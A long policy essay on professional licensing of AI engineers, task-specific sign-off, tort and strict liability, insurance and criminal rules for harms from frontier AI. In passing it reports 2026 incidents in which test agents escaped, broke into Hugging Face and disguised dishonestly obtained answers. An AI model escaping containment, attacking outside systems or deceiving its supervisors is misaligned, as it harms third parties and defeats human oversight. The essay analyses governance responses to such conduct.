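Sharma begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict how patients would fare. One review she cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already started using such tools. Under her proposal, basic errors in such a product would be malpractice, and the engineers could lose the right to practise.

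Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Candidates would study at an accredited university, where courses in safety, security and ethics would become compulsory (few AI degrees require them now), and would have to demonstrate their competence before receiving a licence. Sharma wants one federal licensing board instead of fifty state boards, and points out that the federal government already licenses pilots and reactor operators. The board would include members of the public and equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. It would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model would.

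Engineers would write the profession's technical and ethical standards themselves. Her model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, field-testing draft criteria and inviting public comment. She finds existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison, including the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large American society of computer scientists.

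Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer to the board. After an investigation, the board could impose a fine or retraining, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the training data to the safety tests. Sharma takes this rule from the civil engineers' ruling on the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse. She concedes that state medical boards are short of money and staff and tolerate poor care. To avoid these problems, she proposes a generous budget, open proceedings and perhaps a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards.

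A licence would also change how courts judge an engineer's work. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a common practice was careless, but in a malpractice case it must judge a professional by what competent colleagues customarily do, as expert witnesses describe it. Sharma thinks this would help both injured people and engineers. Injured people could sue the engineer without having been customers, and the records that standards required, like a doctor's notes, would help them show what went wrong. A diligent engineer would not be held liable simply because a jury disliked the outcome.

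That protection could be too generous in a young industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tugs did without radios, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court bound by custom could not have ruled that way. Several leading developers let agents escape from tests in 2026, so under a standard set by custom, an engineer accused of letting one escape could have called experts to testify that this was normal. Written standards stricter than current practice would solve this problem, if the profession could agree on them. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whose work Sharma builds on, doubts that AI engineering is ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is new and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these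 are reasons to create a profession.

Her exemption for research leaves a larger gap. Sharma would not license people who explore AI in research labs or open-source communities, because they are not building anything for the public, just as a doctor studying a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. But the attacks of 2026 arose in research, development and testing, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so under her proposal the people running it might not have needed a licence. For frontier AI, the line between research and practice would have to depend on what a model can do and access, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

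### The power to refuse an order

Sharma expects the licence to help engineers refuse orders from their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if their care would be poor, because that would be malpractice. Similarly, Meta could not order its engineers to publish the weights of highly capable models if the profession decided that doing so was against the public interest. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' malpractice insurance and could be liable themselves, so they would have a financial reason not to give such orders. The licence would also belong to the engineer, who could take it to another company or a start-up. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that engineers could then dissent from an order "without having to resign".

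If a professional standard had forbidden testing hacking agents without live monitoring, licensed staff could have told OpenAI's executives, who were pressing for speed, that they were not allowed to run the tests without monitoring. That answer would have been harder to dismiss than the two employees' warning. It would have worked only if the law also reserved the job for people with a licence, because otherwise the executives could have given it to somebody else.

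The company might still punish an engineer who refused. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and a professional code offers limited protection. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor at a drug company refused to keep working on a medicine high in saccharin, which she thought might be unsafe. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that a code of ethics can sometimes protect an employee who refuses to violate it. But it ruled that the Hippocratic oath, which she had relied on, did not clearly forbid the research, especially as the company could not give the drug to people without the FDA's permission. An AI engineer who cited a general promise to do no harm would probably lose too, but a specific rule about monitoring would give the engineer a much better case.

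*Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (2026) suggests a norm that needs no licensing board. Every software project would have a single owner, usually the technical lead, who could veto decisions that affect safety. Executives could still reassign or fire the owner. But if the owner objected and cited a recognised code of ethics, that would leave a record that would help anyone who later sued the company.

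Formal authority doesn't remove the pressure either, since many of the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA still felt it. But under Sharma's proposal, a licensed AI engineer who gave in to it could lose their career, whereas a Boeing engineer risked little.

### The case made in 2026

The summer's incidents brought the idea new supporters. In September Emma Logan, deputy president of the British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's chartered institute for IT, told a conference in Edinburgh that the AI industry needed to become a profession. As O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, she compared AI developers with doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers, whose qualifications and oversight arose because society had learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. She said a professional must sometimes challenge a decision even when it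 is awkward. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The survey probably overstates the enthusiasm among engineers in general, because its respondents had already joined a professional body and the BCS awards certifications itself.

The BCS also leads a consortium on AI assurance for the British government. Assurance means checking AI systems on behalf of the boards, investors and public bodies that rely on them. Logan called it an "emerging profession" with unclear boundaries. It may still be easier to license than AI engineering as a whole, because assessors already have to judge other people's systems and put their conclusions in writing.

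Jonathan Bellack (2026), who writes a newsletter on technology policy, argues in *Explainer #10* that only engineers know whether their software is sound. He retells a parable by Ken Schwaber, who helped to create a popular method of organising software projects. A cook who has run out of beef could make a burger from a dead squirrel, and the customer, who cannot see into the kitchen, would never know. People trust architects with beams they cannot see, but software engineers have no licence to earn them that trust, so they must rely on their own professionalism when executives press them to cut corners. The comparison only partly fits frontier AI, because the engineers don't fully understand the model either, although they do know which tests they skipped and which alarms they ignored.

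NSPE, the American society of licensed engineers, says people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of an engineering licence. Others would start with an oath, as Suskind (2025) proposes in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. John Nosta, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks an oath would be "more of a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". He is right if nothing happens to people who break it. Doctors swear an oath, but they can also lose their licences.

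A witness mentioned Sharma's article at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University. But the main AI bills in Congress focus on companies and models.

### Why American software engineers have no licence

Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* notes that the debate is decades old. American states license engineers, and in June 1998 Texas became the first to recognise software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering. The state board had no software examination, so it relied on applicants' long experience and references. A year later Steve McConnell, the author of popular books on programming, argued in *After the Gold Rush* for making software engineering a full profession. Bellack thinks the proposal deserved far more attention than it got.

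The ACM came out against licensing in 1999, mainly because it thought software engineers did not yet know enough about making software reliable. A licence would give the public false assurance, since nobody could say which knowledge made a programmer safe. The ACM also objected that states had developed the licence for civil engineers. The first licensing examination covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which many excellent programmers had never studied. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint project to define the field's body of knowledge because it feared the result would become a basis for licences.

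The other large computing society, the IEEE Computer Society, carried on and helped bring about a national examination. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the tests that state boards use, first offered it in April 2013. A total of 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

There were so few candidates partly because hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a programmer at a software company or a designer at Boeing can practise without one. In practice, states mostly enforce licensing for people who offer their services to the public, such as the designers of buildings, although Sharma describes it as normal in every branch of engineering, from civil to electrical. Frontier AI engineers would be exempt unless legislators removed the exemption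 for them. The 81 candidates therefore show that a voluntary licence attracts little interest, but they are much weaker evidence about a compulsory one.

The ACM's doubts about knowledge are more serious. Nobody can yet read the weights of a frontier model and work out why it failed, as a programmer could with code in 1999.

### What licences do for quality

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from midwives. In 1900 they attended about half of American births, many of them with no formal training. Over the next four decades, states and cities began to require licences at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared how deaths changed in places that had adopted a requirement and places that had not. It found that licensing cut maternal mortality by about 7% and may have slightly reduced infant deaths. Because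 the laws started in different years, general improvements in medicine cannot easily explain the result, but some places may have improved care in other ways when they began requiring licences.

Most other studies are less encouraging. An Obama administration review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that quality was better under stricter rules in only two of 12 studies. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed how people hired tradesmen for home repairs through an online platform. Where licensing was stricter, customers received fewer bids and paid more, but were no more satisfied.

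*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15%, reduced employment by about 29%, and reduced the total value that workers and consumers get from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss, because higher wages made up for only 60% of the cost of the extra training. Consumers bore the rest, because they valued the work more, but only enough to offset 80% of the increase in prices. Licensing therefore seems to have improved quality somewhat, but not enough to make up for these losses. The method cannot assess occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, where the case for a licence is strongest.

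Sharma accepts that some licences are absurd, citing a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that even severe critics of licensing favour it where customers cannot judge quality and mistakes hurt other people, and that both conditions hold for AI.

The midwifery laws probably worked by getting untrained people to learn the job or leave it. Frontier developers already hire very able engineers, and the failures of 2026 were caused more by haste and misread alarms than by a lack of training. A licence could reduce haste if it let engineers refuse rushed work, but none of these studies measured that effect. High salaries would make training easy to afford, but a compulsory degree could exclude some of the best people. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and pioneered research into the inner workings of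 neural networks, has no university degree.

### Licences for particular tasks

A doctor's licence covers a whole profession, and the one Sharma proposes would too. Pilots and reactor operators hold narrower licences that permit them to do one job, often on one type of machine. An airline captain needs a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft and must keep passing medical and flying checks. Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give that pilot final authority over it, and so the power to carry out that duty.

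The rules for reactor operators are stricter still. The NRC examines candidates in writing and in a simulator, and licenses them for a particular plant. To stay active, operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. They also take an operating test every year. The licence lapses after six years unless the NRC renews it, and ends if the operator leaves the plant's employment. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator must approve any departure from the plant's licence conditions beforehand.

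Vetting assesses trustworthiness rather than skill. Before scientists in the United States can work with certain dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax or Ebola, the FBI checks them for disqualifying facts such as serious criminal convictions or links to terrorism. The approval lasts for up to three years. For the most dangerous of these pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep watching for warning signs.

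Any of these systems could apply to particular jobs at an AI company without turning thousands of programmers into a profession. One such job would be signing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The table lists some candidate jobs.

| Task | What the person would have to establish | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
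| Approving a training run in which agents use tools | The sandbox is sealed and monitoring covers every agent | Reactor operator |
| Supervising a test of dangerous abilities | The agents can reach only their assigned targets, and somebody can stop them at once | Pilot in command |
| Approving a restart after a serious alarm | Staff understand what happened and have read the earlier alarms | Senior reactor operator |
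| Signing a safety case before release or internal use | The evidence supports the claim that the model is safe enough | Civil engineer who seals a design |
| Handling a frontier model's weights | The person is trustworthy | Vetting for dangerous pathogens |

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has asked for something close to this. Rick Guerra, one of its leaders, wants a credentialed person to have authority to approve or reject an AI project's process and methods.

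Licensed supervisors might have made a difference before the Hugging Face break-in. If someone had been required to sign for restarting the tests after the file service failed in July, that person would have had a strong reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the service. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who makes such decisions, but with a task licence, an outside examiner would also have tested those people, and executives could not simply hand the decision to someone more accommodating.

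### Knowledge, large teams and foreign researchers

An exam can only test knowledge that already exists, which is hardly a problem for the first three tasks in the table. Security engineers already know how to isolate a network and log what happens on it, and an examiner could replay the alarms of June and July 2026 in a simulator to see whether a candidate stops the test. Safety cases are harder to examine. Experts disagree about what would prove that a very capable model is safe, so no exam could show that someone can judge this. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and that minimum standards are useful even when they are incomplete. But doctors can rely on drug trials, and a person who signs a safety case has nothing comparable. The signature should therefore certify that the evidence is complete and honestly presented, not that the model is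 safe.

Sharma's rule about final approval looks harsh for large teams. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and no one person can check the data, the training code, the sandboxes and the test results. If one engineer answered for everything, companies might appoint somebody junior to take the blame. But under Sharma's rule, nobody can escape responsibility by saying that a colleague should have caught the mistake. As a workable compromise, the head of each area could sign for their own part, and the final signatory would be responsible for checking that those statements exist, are consistent and leave no obvious gap. Pilots similarly rely on mechanics' signed records but can refuse to fly if something looks wrong.

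An American board cannot discipline an engineer in London or Beijing who never applies for its licence. A task licence partly avoids this problem, because a legislature can require one for an American company's training run or release without requiring one for its other staff, wherever they work. In aviation, countries recognise each other's pilot licences under an international treaty if the licences meet common standards. No such arrangement exists for AI, and Chinese developers would be entirely outside an American system.

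A slow or expensive licence could also persuade the many foreign researchers at American developers to work elsewhere. The pathogen rules exclude most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. An AI licence based on competence would not need such a rule, although officials might want one for access to model weights.

### Signing for work that AI has done

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing most of the coding at some laboratories. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development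 in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the share clearly rose.

A signature on all of this code would mean little. If engineers spend the same number of hours on review as before, each line gets about one forty-fifth as much attention. Civil engineers may seal only plans that they prepared or directly supervised, and state boards punish those who stamp other people's drawings without proper review. By that standard, hardly anyone at a frontier developer could honestly seal a whole codebase.

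Bellack is more hopeful. In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (2026), Bellack compares coding agents with carpenters and the engineers who direct them with architects, who can stamp a building's plans without having laid a brick. Becoming an architect usually takes more than ten years, and beginners learn by working under licensed colleagues who review everything they do. Software engineers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs, but agents now do that work. Bellack thinks a licence could show who is ready to direct the agents, which matters more now that a beginner with a team of agents can do far more damage than one writing code by hand. *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering* (2026) similarly compares the change to the separation of structural design from the craft of building in the 18th century.

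The comparison has a weakness, because welders don't normally disguise a bad joint to fool the inspector, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to make their answers look as if they had been obtained honestly. An engineer who supervises such agents cannot rely on their reports and needs independent evidence of what they did, such as logs the agents cannot edit. Collecting that evidence will require AI, since no human can read the output of thousands of agents. The licensed person would then have to judge whether the monitoring system was trustworthy.

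Some people would license the AI service instead. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has drafted a model state law under which companies could be licensed to provide medical care through AI, in some cases without a human supervising each patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them. The company would be responsible for the results, but it would not need a doctor on each case who could refuse.

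As AI does more of the work, it becomes less useful to have engineers sign off on code and more useful to have them sign off on a few large decisions, such as whether to start a run, connect it to the internet or restart it after an alarm. An AI agent can run thousands of experiments, but a regulator can't hold it accountable by revoking a licence. The signature matters only if the signer has enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse. A regulator could check this from the company's records by counting how often licensed staff refused or delayed approval and looking at what happened to them afterwards. If nobody at a company had refused in a year of rapid releases, the signatures there would probably be doing very little to check its decisions.

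## Company liability and why some would go further

If licences and approvals fail to prevent harm, or if no law required them, the people harmed can try to sue the company. In the United States, such claims fall mainly under state law, and courts have ruled on very few brought against developers of general-purpose AI.

### What a victim must prove today

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm of a kind that courts compensate. The duty is usually the easiest part to show. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. Two years before the Hugging Face incident, they imagined a model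 that writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable.

Proving that a company was careless is harder. Courts consider expert evidence, industry standards and safety laws. Breaking a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying one does not guarantee that the company wins. The inquiry is also narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares it to a case in which a driver hits somebody. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether OpenAI monitored its tests properly, but probably not whether it should have trained a model that good at hacking.

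An otherwise strong claim can fail on causation. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The developer can also blame the thief. American courts often excuse a company if it could not have foreseen the crime, and they disagree about when to hold it responsible for crimes it could have foreseen. Developers' public warnings about misuse would make it harder for them to argue that a crime was unforeseeable.

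Hugging Face would have had a better case than most victims. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and its employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. But Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigation and repairs, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Product liability lets victims sue the maker of a defective product even if they had no contract with it. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. For a design defect, many states require the victim to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the claim resemble negligence. It is also uncertain whether a model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge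 in Florida let a mother sue over the design of the Character.AI chatbot after her son's death, and treated the app as a product for that purpose. That December, the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet ruled on liability in the chatbot cases.

Even if courts accept that models are products, the law generally covers only products that a company has sold or supplied, which would exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

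### Proposals to change company liability

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts class such activities as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability to the foreseeable harm they cause, so people harmed by AI would have to prove causation but not carelessness. A developer that follows established safety practice is fairly safe from negligence lawsuits, even if it knows the practice is inadequate. Under strict liability, it would save money by making its models safer in ways that no standard yet requires.

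Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that OpenAI's breaches fit this category because nobody can fully remove the danger by taking care. He concedes that the rule has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that making developers pay for all the harm could discourage useful work, because developers receive only part of the benefit that AI brings to society. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly and still make developers pay for harm.

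The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The first, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. An AI model would have to kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. None of the four 2026 incidents discussed earlier seems to have come close to the threshold.

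The second bill, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether people could realistically have stopped it, how well the company had tested it and how secure its systems were. Following normal industry practice would not by itself protect the company. Developers would have to keep records for six years after deployment or release, and if relevant records were missing, a court could assume they would have counted against the company. This would help with the problem that most of the evidence is inside the developer's own systems.

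The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover all AI systems, not only frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. They could claim for physical injury, financial loss and emotional distress. A product's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it never designed the model to behave that way. But the rules on defects refer to the time of "sale or distribution", so they would be difficult to apply to an accident in an internal test. The science-policy tracker AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

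Other proposals would reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government licenses. These bodies would set safety standards and audit each developer every year. In exchange, nobody could sue a certified developer over harm from other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer cannot sensibly pay for everything people do with intelligence. He also objects that lawsuits target the richest company instead of the one most at fault, and that only about half of the money reaches victims.

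The protection Ball proposes would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, its developer probably should be liable. For misuse, the main danger is that certified companies would do only what the standard required. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could stop safety practice from improving while the field is still young.

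An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offers similar protection on much easier terms. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives thresholds for these harms close to those of the ARCH Act, including 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, so the two bills would apply nearly opposite rules to the same disasters.

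| Rule | Who could have to pay | What the victim must prove, besides causation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence today | Any company | Lack of reasonable care and foreseeable harm |
| Weil's strict liability | Frontier developers | Foreseeable harm from the dangerous activity |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Harm above the catastrophe threshold |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | A defect |
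| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, sometimes deployers | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect |
| Ball's certification, for misuse by others | Certified developers | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

All these rules work by making a company pay, so they work less well when it cannot. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

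Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It reduces the expected harm to society by 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, which is twice its cost. But a company that can pay at most $30 billion reduces its own expected payments by only $30 million, so it skips the precaution if it cares only about money. The spending would make financial sense only if the company had at least $50 billion at stake.

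This example assumes strict liability. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can work better for such companies, because a careful company owes nothing. If courts reliably recognised that skipping the precaution was careless, the company would expect to pay $60 million (0.2% of $30 billion) if it skipped the precaution and nothing if it took it, so it would spend the $50 million. However, victims would have to prove that the precaution would have prevented the disaster, and in this example it would do so only half the time. They would also have trouble showing that the precaution was reasonable to expect if no other developer took it.

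Companies seem to respond to this limit on what they can lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage, small producers cut their output and polluted less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

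Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the company and the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Google and Meta could pay a $20 billion claim, that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive one if investors gave them more money, and that smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. His figures come from mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since then and could probably pay more now, but a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars could still exceed what any of these companies could pay.

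The ARCH Act does little about this, because it doesn't require a developer to hold insurance or assets. Its strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, applies only to catastrophes, when the company is least likely to be able to pay. The AI LEAD Act would let victims claim from the business that deployed the model if the developer was insolvent. That helps them recover money, but many deployers would be poorer than the developer.

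Trout himself doubts that a lack of money is the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He thinks the race for customers and the overconfidence of founders matter more. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that if liability depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, the most optimistic developer will go ahead first, whether or not its model is the safest. A company that believes a disaster is impossible will not spend $50 million to prevent it, even if it can afford to.

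### What sanctions on employees could add

Suppose the law also made an engineer pay for the disaster with everything they owned, worth $2 million. The precaution would reduce that person's expected loss by 0.1% of this amount, or $2,000. It would take 10,000 such engineers to supply the missing $20 million of incentive. These payments would add almost nothing, so any useful deterrence must come from prison, disqualification or a lost reputation.

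In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell examined when it is worthwhile to punish employees as well as hold their company liable. A company that must pay for harm wants its employees to be careful and can punish those who are not, but normally the worst it can do is dismiss them. That may not be enough to deter an employee who could easily find another job. The state can impose heavier penalties, including prison, so it can deter carelessness when the company's own discipline is too weak.

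One objection is that AI companies already have strong ways to discipline their staff. They pay partly in shares that employees usually receive over several years, so dismissal can cost an engineer far more than a few months' salary. If that is enough to make people careful, a public penalty would mainly add fear and legal costs.

But a company uses these tools only to get what it wants. In the example, the company prefers to skip the precaution, so it has no reason to punish an engineer who skips it and may punish one who insists on it. Polinsky and Shavell's argument deals with careless employees at a company that wants them to take care. The events at OpenAI before July look more like the reverse, since employees asked for better monitoring and executives put speed first. Sanctioning junior engineers would have targeted the wrong people, so it matters exactly which individuals the law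 would cover.

A manager who approves the $50 million for better monitoring spends the company's money, but may personally have to accept a delayed release or a smaller bonus. Suppose the precaution would cost the manager a $1 million bonus. If the state punishes managers only after a disaster, the precaution lowers the manager's chance of punishment by 0.1 percentage points, so the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $1 billion to outweigh the bonus. If inspectors instead caught one in ten managers who skipped the precaution, even when no harm followed, the punishment would need to be only as bad as losing $10 million. For a well-paid executive, a prison sentence or a lifelong ban from the industry might be that bad.

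These calculations assume that managers weigh risks rationally, and whether real managers respond to personal penalties is an empirical question. But they do suggest that punishing people for breaking specific safety duties would deter far more than punishing them only after a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require the company to carry insurance for damages beyond what it could pay itself. The insurer would base the premium on the danger, so the company would pay for risk every year instead of only after a disaster. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. With the $30 billion in the example, the total at stake would be $50 billion. The precaution would then save the company exactly the $50 million it costs, provided the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium by the full $20 million. The most insurance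 the market could offer would barely solve the problem for a $100 billion disaster, and would not solve it for a larger one.

Insurers must also be able to set a sensible price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance and that insurers can estimate their likelihood and size. AI disasters have almost no claims history. An insurer that underestimates the risk takes on a danger it does not understand, and overestimating it may make the insurance unaffordable. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their losses.

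Trout nevertheless thinks that insurers could make frontier AI safer if the law required cover only for catastrophes. He would encourage developers to form a jointly owned, specialised insurer and would bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. An insurer with only a few clients could inspect them closely and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund this research.

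*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours an insurer owned by the industry, and would raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If the harm would still bankrupt the responsible developer, the other developers would share the remaining bill under the proposal. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, up to a legal cap. A cap leaves the public bearing the risk of the worst disasters. Weil opposes one for AI because engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe.

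Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or investors to put up the money. The insurer's decision would work much like a licence, and would be limited by the same shortage of reliable tests. A rule that began at deployment would also fail to cover internal testing. Trout's example of a suitable risk is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, so it would make sense for his insurance requirement to begin with training.

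### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened, while the developers still have the money. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

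This could restore the missing incentive in the earlier example, where the company cannot pay $70 billion of the $100 billion harm. Suppose ten smaller accidents happen for every disaster, and a court adds $7 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. If the precaution halves the number of smaller accidents as well as the chance of disaster, it saves the company another $70 million. Together with the original $30 million, that equals the full $100 million benefit to society.

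The method depends on there being enough near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, they probably could not deter the most extreme risks. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that the size of the award should depend on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk. A court would need to understand that connection very well to get the award right.

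Existing law is another obstacle. In Weil's example the punitive award is 200 times the victims' losses, but the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. If the jury put that chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

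A more basic problem is that somebody has to sue. Hugging Face did not, so no jury would have considered punitive damages. A legislature could let a state attorney general sue, but the payment would then be closer to a public fine than to damages.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

A criminal case doesn't depend on the victim's willingness to sue. American courts can already convict a company for crimes its employees commit at work, but most crimes require a guilty state of mind, and an AI agent is not an employee. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would count an AI system's conduct as the company's own. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would still have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

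Slabe would instead make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by its AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law. Running a model internally would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British fraud law. Under that law, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Placing the burden of proof on the company makes sense for AI because the developer holds the logs, test plans and emails. Slabe rejects a version without the defence because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction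 expresses.

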